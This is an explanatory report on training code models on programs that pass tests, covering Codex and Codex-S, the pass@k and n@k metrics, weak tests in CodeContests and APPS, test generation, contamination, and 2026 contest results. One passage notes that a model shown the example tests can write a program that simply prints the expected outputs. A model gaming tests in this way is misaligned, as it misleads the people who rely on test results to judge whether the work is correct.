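# Fine-tuning code models on solutions that pass tests, from Codex to 2026

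## Training a code model on programs that pass tests

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually from a description in ordinary English. It is easy to check whether a program works by running it on inputs with known answers. Since 2021, researchers have used this check in training. They let a model write many programs for one problem, run them all, and fine-tune a model on the ones that pass. They have also used the check to pick training problems and to choose which answer to submit.

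Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced Codex, the model that most of this work starts from, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (July 2021). The AI company OpenAI trained it on Python files from the code-hosting site GitHub. (Since May 2025, OpenAI has also used the name for a separate product, a coding agent.) A sample is one program drawn at random from a model for a given problem. With one sample per problem, Codex solved 28.8 percent of a set of 164 short Python problems. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program worked on roughly 70 percent of them.

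### How a language model writes a program

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 continuations 20 tokens long.

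If the decoder always takes the likeliest token, the same prompt yields the same program every time, at least under fixed computing conditions. To get a hundred different programs, the decoder has to draw at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The decoder divides each score z by T before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

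Hydari and Iqbal give an example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, which have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 0.64 at temperature T = 1, 0.87 at T = 0.5 and 0.45 at T = 2. The least likely token rises from 0.02 at T = 1 to 0.08 at T = 2. Low temperature therefore makes samples repetitive, and high temperature makes them varied. Small changes in these probabilities add up over a program because the model samples many tokens to write it.

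Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example here is a problem x with a solution y, and training adjusts the model's weights so that y becomes more probable after x. The loss to minimize, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, write it, averages this sum over the examples:

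L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

The training loss sums the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the solution y. It doesn't depend on whether y is correct. Training raises the probability of wrong programs in the training set just as it does for right ones, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the examples.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if a model samples at temperature 1 and then trains on everything it sampled, the expected first update to its weights is zero, because probabilities must sum to one and so the pushes toward different outputs cancel. (Their own method, which uses no tests, avoids this by changing how the model samples.) Removing the programs that fail the tests breaks this cancellation. For a single problem, the same algebra shows that the expected first update then points exactly in the direction that raises the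 log of the model's chance of passing.

### Running the tests

A unit test runs a program on a given input and compares the output with the expected one. Competition problems come with example tests, which are input-output pairs printed in the problem statement, and hidden tests, which are used only for grading. A verified solution is a program that passes every test it was run on, but it may still be incorrect. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked a model for a function that recognizes Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on) and got one that returned True only for 383, the one Woodall number in the tests.

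Running code that nobody has read is also a security risk. Chen and colleagues point out that GitHub is known to hold malicious programs and that generated programs are often incorrect. They therefore ran all the programs in a sandbox, an environment that keeps a program from changing the host machine, remaining on it, or sending data out. Their sandbox used gVisor, which imitates the host's resources to separate the program from the real machine. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

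### The basic loop

Put together, these pieces give a procedure with five steps:

1. Take a problem that has tests.
2. Draw k programs for it from a model.
3. Run each program on the tests in a sandbox.
4. Keep the programs that pass all the tests and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune a model on the problems paired with the programs that remain.

This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The number k is the sample budget, and the share of samples that the filter accepts is the yield.

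In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran one round of the loop. They lightly trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 solved problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. They then sampled 8 programs from it for each of 1,500 further problems, 12,000 in all. At least one program passed every test on 527 of these problems. Fine-tuning on 1,300 passing programs, alongside the original solutions, raised the share of new problems the model solved on the first try from 20.4 to 25.5 percent. The other 973 problems supplied no new training programs because the model failed all eight tries, so the loop can only get training programs from problems the sampling model already solves occasionally.

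Zhou and colleagues trained a model on its own output, which is called self-distillation. In distillation, a model is trained on another model's output, so a weak model can learn from examples it could not have produced. For example, *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) used a 235-billion-parameter teacher to write test inputs on which two given programs behave differently, kept about 60,000 successful attempts, and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on them.

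### Three places to filter

Drawing programs and running tests can serve three purposes, and it is easy to mix them up because the machinery is the same.

Researchers can filter problems, training solutions, or answers at test time. Chen and colleagues filtered problems. They sampled 100 programs for each candidate training problem and dropped the problem if none passed, reasoning that it was either ambiguous or too hard. They then trained the model on reference solutions rather than the sampled programs. The loop above filters training solutions, so the sampled programs that pass become the training data. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, filtered answers at test time. They sampled up to a million programs for a new problem, ran them on the example tests, and discarded about 99 percent before submitting any.

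Filtering answers doesn't change the model's weights, so getting the gain requires new samples for every problem. Filtering training solutions takes a lot of compute once, and afterward the model may do better with a single sample. The cases in this report differ in which of the three they do, and some combine them. Zhang and colleagues don't check any program for correctness at any stage of building their training data.

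### Why tests replaced text matching

Researchers used to grade generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. The usual score was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share. This can give a wrong program a high score and a correct program a low one. For example, "return a + b" and "return a - b" are nearly the same text, but at most one is correct. A loop and a recursive function may compute the same thing with little text in common.

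Chen and colleagues tested how well BLEU separates right programs from wrong ones. They scored all the programs that their 12-billion-parameter model had written for the 164 problems at temperature 0.8, and compared right and wrong programs problem by problem. The scores overlapped heavily, so no cut-off would have separated the two groups, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. The published evidence is a bit thin, since they plot only four randomly chosen problems and give no overall figure for the overlap. But Austin and colleagues, working at Google at about the same time with different problems and a different model, also found little correlation between BLEU and the share of samples that solved a task. One reason they give is that renaming variables lowers the score without changing what the program does.

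Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) had already used test cases in *SPoC* to judge which translations of pseudocode into full programs were correct. Searching through up to 100 compiled candidates per problem raised their success rate from 25.6 to 44.7 percent. According to Li and colleagues, researchers generally switched to grading by tests because models had become good enough to write whole working programs, so it made sense to test them.

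### pass@k

The standard measure built on tests is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes all the tests, averaged over problems. Kulal and colleagues measured it directly, by drawing k programs and seeing whether any passed. That is noisy, because another k programs might have gone differently. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n (200 in their paper, for k up to 100), count the c programs that pass, and compute for each problem

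pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no passing one.

If n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five programs, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them use only the eight failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Using the pass rate of 2 in 10 to compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 0.67, which is too low.

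Getting two passes in ten samples doesn't show that the shortcut is the worse formula. If the model's true chance of passing is exactly 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67, which is what the shortcut gives. But ten samples will not always contain two passes, so the table shows what each formula gives for every count, with the true chance held at 0.2.

| Passing programs out of 10 | How often this happens | Estimator | Shortcut |
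|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 or more | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Averaged over all possible sets of ten samples, the estimator equals the true value, while the shortcut falls well below it. Any five of ten independent samples are themselves five independent samples, so averaging over all such groups introduces no bias. The shortcut in effect draws from the ten with replacement, so it may count the same failure twice. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still underestimates even when n is more than five times k, and that the error shrinks as n grows, so a team could appear to have a better model merely by drawing more samples.

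The estimator is still widely used. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) adopts it as standard practice, and Zhou and colleagues use it to estimate coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample passes at a given budget. The number of samples, n, must be large enough, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) puts a sufficient n at two to four times k. The samples must also be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that take a single program and use its number of test cases as n, which measures something else.

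Pass@k is averaged over problems, so for large k it depends heavily on the hard ones. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred samples, at least one is nearly certain to pass on each of the first two problems. On the third, the probability rises to about 0.39, which leaves most of the remaining room for improvement there.

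The best temperature also depends on k. For a 679-million-parameter Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A low temperature keeps a single sample close to the likeliest program, while a high one makes a hundred samples less likely to repeat the same failure. Austin and colleagues found that higher temperatures overtook lower ones within 10 samples. Li and colleagues agree that larger sample counts favor higher temperatures, but they found that a wide range of temperatures made little difference to AlphaCode, so the setting may matter less in some systems than it did for Codex.

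### n@k

A model with a high pass@100 usually produces at least one working program in a hundred attempts, but pass@k relies on the hidden tests to identify it. A competitor in a programming contest cannot run those tests before submitting. The competitor submits a program, learns whether it passed, and receives a penalty if it did not.

Li and colleagues therefore use n@k, the share of problems solved when a system draws k samples but may submit only n of them for grading. Here n is the number of submissions, not the number of programs drawn as in the estimator above. The system may choose which n to submit by any method that uses only what a contestant would have, such as the example tests. When n equals k, the system submits every sample and n@k equals pass@k, so pass@k is the upper bound on n@k.

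In the worked example, suppose four of the ten programs pass the example tests and two of those four are correct. With five samples and one submission picked blindly, the chance of success is 0.20. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (2024) gives a formula for the chance of success when only programs that pass the example tests are submitted. The formula gives 0.49 for one submission and 0.73 for two. The ceiling is 0.78, the chance that the five samples include a correct program.

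Codex shows the same pattern on real problems. It solved 4.1 percent of the introductory APPS problems with one unfiltered sample and 25.0 percent when all of a thousand samples were graded. When it submitted only one program, chosen from the samples that passed the three example tests, it solved 22.8 percent. On the harder interview-level problems the figures were 0.14, 3.7 and 2.6 percent, so choosing one program lost more than a quarter of the problems that the thousand samples had solved.

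## Competition problems as training data and as a benchmark

Most of the problems used in this research come from programming contests. A contest usually gives entrants five to ten problems and about three hours. Each problem statement describes the task, the input and output formats, and the time and memory limits, with an example or two. The statement contains all the information a solver needs, whereas in everyday software work the right program often depends on thousands of lines of other code or on what a customer had in mind.

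Codeforces holds contests every week and grades submissions automatically on hidden tests. It had more than 500,000 active users when Li and colleagues used its data. The site rates the difficulty of its problems from roughly 800 to 3500 and keeps entrants' correct and incorrect submissions. Researchers can therefore collect problems, tests, difficulty ratings and human solutions from one place.

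Li and colleagues give the example of a medium-difficulty problem called Backspace. The program receives two strings, s and t, and must decide whether someone typing s could end up with t by pressing backspace instead of some of the letters. It has two seconds to process an input of up to 100,000 pairs. Trying every combination of backspaces would take far too long, but comparing the two strings from the end is fast enough. The problem statement doesn't explain this method, so a model has to find it as well as write the code, whereas earlier test problems mostly asked a model to turn instructions into code.

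### Four datasets

Four collections of problems recur in this research. One is HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex. Its problems don't come from contests, but researchers use it alongside the other three.

| Dataset | Problems | Source | Date rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | 164 | Written by hand at OpenAI | None | Grading |
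| APPS (2021) | 10,000 | Coding and contest sites | None | Training and grading |
| CodeContests (2022) | 13,610 | Codeforces and older collections | Training problems are older than grading problems | Training and grading |
| LiveCodeBench (2024) | Grows over time; 511 in one version | LeetCode, AtCoder, Codeforces | Users pick problems by release date | Grading |

CodeContests has 13,328 problems for training, 117 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 165 for the final test. The average training problem has about 920 human submissions in C++, Python and Java, of which roughly 330 are correct. Researchers can run the incorrect submissions to check whether the tests reject them.

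Contest problems remain a common source of training data. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 of them. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model on 1.2 million solutions from a stronger model, with the reasoning written out. Fine-tuning raised the Nvidia model's success rate on LiveCodeBench Pro, a separate and harder benchmark, from 17.6 to 70.7 percent. For the reinforcement learning that followed, they dropped problems whose grading was unreliable or slow, which left 3,219.

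### Wrong programs that pass

Even a large set of tests can still be poor. For each dataset, Li and colleagues took 50 problems whose tests their 1-billion-parameter model had passed, and read one passing program per problem.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | No time limits |
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
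| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

A program in the last column may use a correct method that would break the contest's time limit. The added tests were much less effective against these programs than against wrong ones. One likely reason is that slow programs fail on long inputs, and Codeforces doesn't display tests in full when they are longer than about 400 characters. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, timed the original CodeContests tests on a cleaned set of problems. The tests took 0.088 seconds on average, and 99 percent finished within half a second.

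The 4 percent comes from two programs in an audit of only 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 14 percent. For CodeContests and APPS, the audit also covers only validation problems. The CodeContests training problems have about 96 tests each, fewer than half as many as the validation problems, and Li and colleagues removed problems with weak tests only from the validation and test sets. More than 4 percent of the samples that pass the training tests are therefore probably wrong.

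The sample budgets differ as well, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the tests. A million attempts give a wrong program far more chances to pass than 200 do, which makes the 4 percent more impressive, as Li and colleagues point out. The percentages also depend on the model, since a better model writes fewer wrong programs and fewer would pass the same tests.

### Why harder problems give dirtier data

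The effect of the model's success rate is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct and f the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. If the tests accept every correct program, the precision of the filter is

precision = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

Suppose f is 0.5 percent and a researcher draws 1,000 samples for each of three problems.

| Chance that a sample is correct | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Precision |
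|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 98% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 17% |

About the same number of wrong programs pass the tests, but the number of correct ones falls from 200 to 1, so the same tests leave a much larger share of wrong programs in the data on harder problems. To reach 98 percent precision on the second problem, the tests would have to accept only one in about 5,000 wrong programs, instead of one in 200.

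The share of wrong programs in the training set also depends on how researchers choose among the programs that pass. If they keep everything from the first two problems, 9 of 219 programs are wrong, or about 4 percent. Keeping one program per problem prevents easy problems from dominating the training set, but half the programs then come from the harder problem, and the expected share of wrong ones rises to about 18 percent.

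The calculation simplifies by holding f fixed, although lucky guesses pass more often on a problem with a yes-or-no answer than on one that asks for a long list. The calculation still helps to explain how 62 percent of the audited CodeContests programs could be wrong. With a million samples per problem, a model "solves" many problems for which it almost never writes a correct program. On those problems, even very strict tests let through more wrong programs than right ones.

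### Making new tests

Li and colleagues brought the rate down from 62 to 4 percent by adding tests and dropping problems with too few. They made each new input by changing an existing one at random, flipping bits in binary inputs, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or replacing characters in strings. To get the right answer for a new input, they ran 30 correct solutions on it and kept the input only if all 30 printed the same output.

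Test generation stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. It fell short of 200 on 6.3 percent of problems because their input formats were too complex. The validation and final test sets include only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests that call for at least two different outputs, so that a program that always prints YES can't pass.

Agreement among 30 solutions is good evidence that a test's output is correct, but weaker evidence that its input is legal. Suppose a problem statement promises a sorted list, and a random change puts two numbers out of order. If none of the 30 solutions depends on the order, they will agree and the test will stay. A correct program that uses binary search may then fail it. In a sample of 2,000 problems, *CodeHacker* (2026) found that only 71 percent of CodeContests tests satisfied the constraints in the problem statements.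 The agreement check can also discard tests for problems with several right answers, because correct solutions may print different outputs.

### Later repairs

In 2023, EvalPlus extended HumanEval's tests about 80-fold, and models' scores fell as the new tests caught wrong programs that had passed the original ones. For contest problems, researchers have since used language models to write programs that create tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) replaced all the original CodeContests tests in this way. For each problem, a model writes a generator, which prints inputs, and a validator, which checks that an input meets the constraints in the problem statement.

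*AutoCode* (2025) explains that the validator reduces false negatives by keeping correct programs from failing on malformed inputs, while the generator reduces false positives by producing varied inputs. A third program, the checker, judges the output. For problems with several right answers, *Solvita* (2026) uses a checker that verifies the output directly instead of comparing it with a reference answer.

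*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) applied model-written tests to 26,600 problems and raised precision by 11.2 percentage points and recall by 11.0 on average. *CodeContests-O* (2026) revised its tests over three rounds, using feedback from each, and compared them with the earlier sets:

| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| *CodeContests+*, smallest set | 85.7% | 14.0% |
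| *CodeContests+*, largest set | 83.8% | 10.7% |
| *CodeContests-O* | 89.4% | 9.1% |

The two middle rows come from running the same generators once and five times. The extra tests rejected more wrong programs, but also more correct ones. The revised tests did better on both counts.

These acceptance rates for wrong programs are far above the 0.5 percent in the worked example, but they don't apply directly to a model's samples. Contest entrants have usually tried a program on the examples before submitting it, whereas nearly all of AlphaCode's samples failed the examples. A wrong submission is therefore probably closer to correct than a typical wrong sample.

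The low acceptance rates for correct programs seem to have two main causes, illegal test inputs and problems that need a special checker, such as those with several right answers. After removing illegal inputs, *CodeHacker* found that the CodeContests tests accepted 99 percent of correct programs on ordinary problems, but only 85 percent on those that need a special checker. It used a different sample of problems, so the comparison with the earlier rates is rough.

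Cleaning old data can also mean discarding much of it. Chambon and colleagues started with 12,275 CodeContests problems and reran the human solutions on the original tests. For each problem, they had a model write ten test generators, drew 15 candidate tests from each, and kept the tests on which the human solutions agreed. When a supposedly correct solution failed a new test, it was hard to tell whether the test was invalid, the solution was mislabeled or the problem was unsuitable. They chose to lose some good material to get cleaner labels. They ended up with 430,215 new correctness tests but only 2,723 problems, less than a quarter of the original number.

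### Searching for the input that breaks a program

A few well-chosen inputs are better at finding mistakes than many random ones, because a correct program and a nearly correct one give the same result on most legal inputs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* tested this on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) and found that majority voting among 64 candidate programs selected better programs with 16 of the official test inputs than with 64 random ones.

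Contest communities already look for such inputs. On some sites, users can "hack" an accepted program by finding a legal input on which it fails. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BEYOND THE VERDICT*, trained a model called Arbiter to do the same. It receives a problem and one program, runs experiments in a sandbox, and writes a generator for an input that should break the program. On 1,046 submissions that had passed a site's standard tests before users broke them, Arbiter broke 51 percent, compared with 31 percent for the same model before training. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67 percent without tools.

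Models were much worse at this in mid-2025. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) reported success rates of 37 percent for GPT-4.1 and 44 percent for Qwen3-32B, though on a different set of faulty programs. Even a very good searcher can only prove that a program is wrong, by finding an input that breaks it. If the search fails, the program may still be wrong.

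Some programs pass tests without solving the task. The model is given the example tests, so it can write a program that just prints the expected outputs. CodeContests problems have only about two example tests each, so a wrong program can easily pass a filter that uses only those. The Backspace example contains four yes-or-no questions, and a program that guesses at random has a one in sixteen chance of getting them all right. Hidden tests are harder to pass without solving the task, because the model isn't given them and would have to get lucky or have memorized the problem.

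A formal proof would cover every legal input. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write such proofs, using a benchmark of 1,006 contest problems. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, wrote working code for 97.5 percent of the problems but completed the proof for only 13.8 percent. A proof shows only that a program meets its formal specification, which may be wrong. Xie and colleagues found 60 specifications that were too loose. One, for finding a number's positions in a list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

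### Contamination and dated splits

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a problem's solution in training, so a passing program may show only that the model remembers it. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many contest problems. For CodeContests, Li and colleagues separated the training data from the validation and test problems by date. All their training data, including the GitHub code for the first stage of training, appeared online by July 14, 2021. The validation problems are from roughly the next two months, and the test problems are newer.

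Splitting problems by date keeps test solutions out of a model's training data only if that data was collected before the split date. Most current models were trained on text collected long after 2021, so their training data may well include solutions to the CodeContests test problems. CodeContests is still good for training, where a problem's age doesn't matter.

LiveCodeBench addresses this by adding problems from new contests, as *ARIADNE* (2026) describes, so researchers can grade a model only on problems newer than its training data. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, for instance, used 175 problems from February 2025 onward. A short date range leaves few problems, and scores from different ranges aren't directly comparable because one set of problems may be harder than another.

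Distillation makes contamination harder to rule out. Ficek and colleagues used two 2025 contests for grading and removed all of those contests' problems from their fine-tuning data. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that wrote their training solutions, came out in 2026, so it could have learned the problems in its own training and passed on some of that knowledge through its solutions. For a cleaner test, they entered a contest whose problems no outsiders had seen.

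### Scores in 2026

That contest was the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for school students, held in August. It awards partial credit, with a maximum score of 600. The system that Ficek and colleagues built for it, using a 550-billion-parameter Nvidia model, scored 535.4. A gold medal required 361.12 points, and the human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, but it wasn't an official entrant and the organizers didn't supervise the run.

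Weaker models can also reach gold with help. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, the same problems and up to 50 submissions for each. Its expected score was 334.6 when it revised its programs using the contest judge's feedback, and 385.5 when it used Arbiter's reports on what was wrong.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the university equivalent. Its 2025 World Finals had 12 problems and gave no partial credit. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI system solved all 12. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would have placed it second among the university teams. The Decoder also reported that an OpenAI system beat every human in a July 2026 contest on the Japanese site AtCoder.

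These systems made many attempts or combined several models. With a single sample per problem, open models still differ clearly in their scores on contest benchmarks, as these results from Ficek and colleagues show. The IOI column gives the share of available points, and the other two columns give the share of problems solved.

| Model | LiveCodeBench Pro | ICPC 2025 | IOI 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
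| Nemotron-3-Nano (30B) | 17.6% | 16.9% | 21.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.4% | 45.8% | 40.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550B) | 72.6% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.2% | 69.6% | 56.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 83.8% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

The ICPC column has only 12 problems, so the top two models there differ by about half a problem. The strongest models have the most room to improve on IOI. Smaller models can also still improve on the original LiveCodeBench. In 2026, Chambon and colleagues reported that CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, solved 54.4 percent of that benchmark's problems on the first try. Easier problems are less useful for comparing the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 already solved nearly all of the easier ones in *VeriContest*.

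For the newest models, that leaves the hardest problems from recent contests. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 网易, describes an informal test on a Codeforces problem from November 21, 2026 that only one of 519 contestants had solved. Five days later, GPT-6.2 Astra produced a program in under 13 minutes and Gemini 4 in under 16. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools in that run, returned only a command for checking its idea by brute force. Both finished programs matched a brute-force solution on 10,000 small cases. On larger inputs, the testers could only check that the two programs gave the same answers, and they didn't submit either one to Codeforces.

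## Codex-S: fine-tuning on tested human solutions

In a HumanEval problem, the model must write the body of a function given its name and a short description (docstring). Most Python code on GitHub looks different, and includes classes, scripts, configuration files and files that just store data. Chen and colleagues suspected that this mismatch lowered Codex's scores. They collected about 50,000 functions with descriptions and tests, used Codex to discard the unsuitable ones, and fine-tuned Codex on the rest. They named the result Codex-S, after "supervised fine-tuning".

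### Contest problems and traced functions

About 10,000 of the problems came from programming contest and interview-preparation websites. The team used each problem statement as a docstring, so that the problem looked like one from HumanEval. These sites often hide their tests, so the team wrote tests based on the examples in the statements. They got more tests by submitting wrong solutions, since some sites show the test that a program failed.

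The other 40,000 or so came from open-source projects. Many projects use continuous integration, a service that installs the project and runs its tests whenever someone changes the code. Chen and colleagues ran the commands listed in the configuration files inside their sandbox, and used Python's sys.setprofile to record each function's inputs and outputs during the tests. Each recorded call can serve as a unit test. For example, if a function returned "hello-world" when called with "Hello World", a new version of the function has to do the same.

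Millions of functions were available in principle, but most were unusable. Some took no input or returned nothing. Others handled objects that Python can't save and reload unless the whole project is installed. In traced tests, the expected output is whatever the original function returned, so the original always passes, even if it has a bug.

Contest problems require algorithms, whereas the traced functions are mostly building blocks of command-line tools and mainly require a model to follow the description. Some of those descriptions were poor. The team also trained a model on the same problems to write docstrings from code, and it produced "I just found this function online" as one of its docstrings.

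### The solvability filter

If a problem's docstring is vague, a reasonable program may fail the tests. To find these cases, Chen and colleagues had the 12-billion-parameter Codex write 100 programs for each problem. If none passed the tests, they dropped the problem as either ambiguous or too difficult. They repeated the check several times to remove problems whose results change from run to run, such as writing a function that counts its own calls.

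The filter can't tell an ambiguous problem from a hard one. If a single sample passes with probability p, at least one of 100 passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100:

| Chance that one sample passes | Chance that the problem survives one check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

The check therefore usually removed any problem that Codex solved only once in a thousand attempts, even if the description was clear. Such a problem was even less likely to remain if it had to pass every repeat of the check.

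Weak tests, by contrast, make a problem more likely to be kept, because a wrong program that passes counts as a success. This does less harm here than in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where the wrong program would become a training example.

### What the model trained on

The team fine-tuned Codex-S on contest solutions it had collected and on the original code of the traced functions. It also sampled programs from a model, but used them only to decide which problems to keep, so Codex-S is not an early case of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Checking 50,000 problems once takes about five million samples, and none of them became training data.

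The loss is the usual one, with the function's name and docstring as x and the reference solution as y, so the model isn't trained to predict the docstring. Christopoulou, Lampouras and colleagues (2022), in *PanGu-Coder*, tested a similar choice at Huawei with a 317-million-parameter model. It solved 17.1 percent of HumanEval when they trained it on the code alone, and 12 to 13 percent when they added either of two losses on the docstring. Those losses involved masking random words, so they differ somewhat from the docstring loss Codex-S would have used.

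Chen and colleagues used a tenth of Codex's learning rate and kept the same schedule. They stopped training when the loss on held-out problems leveled off, after less than 10 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for Codex.

### Results on HumanEval

With one sample per problem, the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8 percent of the problems before fine-tuning and 37.7 percent after. With 100 samples per problem, Codex-S produced at least one passing program for 77.5 percent of them. Across all model sizes, fine-tuning added an average of 6.5 percentage points with one sample and 15.1 with 100. Codex-S did about as well as Codex models with ten to a hundred times as many parameters.

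The gain from fine-tuning depended on model size. With 100 samples, the 12-billion-parameter Codex already solved 70 to 72 percent of the problems (the paper gives both figures), so fine-tuning added only 5 to 7 points. The average gain across model sizes was 15.1 points, so some of the smaller models must have gained far more. With one sample, by contrast, the largest model gained more than the average.

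The paper is slightly unclear about which temperature produced the 37.7 percent. The caption of its headline chart gives 0.8 for all samples, but the results section gives 0 for single samples, and a later table lists Codex-S at 32.2 percent with a temperature of 0.8. The 37.7 percent therefore probably comes from temperature 0. A user who sampled one program at 0.8 would have seen a smaller improvement.

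When generating more than one sample per problem, Codex-S worked best at slightly higher temperatures than Codex. Its best temperature for 100 samples was 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that Codex-S may have a narrower distribution, meaning that it puts more of its probability on fewer programs. A narrower model needs a higher temperature to produce the same variety. For example, if fine-tuning multiplied every token's score by 1.25, sampling at temperature 1 would give the same probabilities as sampling the original model at 0.8. Real fine-tuning changes some scores more than others, and the team didn't measure the narrowing directly. Alternatively, Codex-S may benefit more from variety because more of its unusual programs work.

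### Choosing a program by its probability

A programmer who uses autocomplete usually has no tests and wants to see one suggestion, not a hundred. Chen and colleagues therefore tried choosing the sample to which the model itself gave the highest probability. For a program of m tokens, they averaged the log-probabilities:

score = (1/m) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Ranking programs by the sum of their token log-probabilities penalizes length, because every extra token adds a negative number. For example, if each token has probability 0.8 in a 20-token program and 0.9 in a 60-token program, the sums are −4.5 and −6.3. The short program ranks higher, although the long one has more probable tokens. The averages are −0.22 and −0.11, so ranking by average puts the long program first. In the Codex experiments, choosing by the average beat choosing at random, while choosing by the sum could do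 slightly worse than random.

Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability from 100 Codex-S samples solved 44.5 percent of the problems. A random sample at temperature 0.8 solved 32.2 percent, and choosing a correct program whenever the samples included one would have solved 77.5 percent, so the method achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. The team also tried choosing the program from which the docstring-writing model was most likely to reproduce the original description. This beat random choice but did worse than average log-probability.

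Model confidence has been a less reliable guide in later work. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) compared ways to choose among eight programs on 150 LiveCodeBench problems, using two open models with 22 and 32 billion parameters. Choosing by log-probability did worst, behind even a random pick from the candidates that had passed screening. These problems are much harder than HumanEval's, and there were only eight candidates to choose from instead of 100, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

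Comparing what the programs do seems to work better. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) groups programs that behave the same way before choosing one. With five samples from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, this raised the score on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with many more tests, from 82.2 to 88.4 percent. Choosing a correct program whenever the five samples included one would have given 93.9 percent. Models have also improved since Codex-S. With a single sample per problem, Qwen3-4B, which has a third as many parameters as Codex-S, solved 74.8 percent of the same problems under the stricter tests.

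### Codex on APPS

In their APPS experiment, Chen and colleagues used the example tests to filter the model's answers instead of filtering training problems. They ran Codex without the extra fine-tuning on the 5,000 test problems, drawing 1,000 samples per problem at temperature 0.6. Most APPS problems ask for a complete program that reads input and prints output, unlike most of Codex's training data, so the team added one example from the problem statement to the prompt to show the format.

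On the hardest problems, labeled "competition", a single unfiltered sample solved 0.02 percent. Grading all 1,000 samples raised this to 3.2 percent, and grading only one sample that had passed the example tests gave 3.0 percent. At every difficulty level, one filtered sample solved more problems than 100 unfiltered ones, though it was selected from 1,000.

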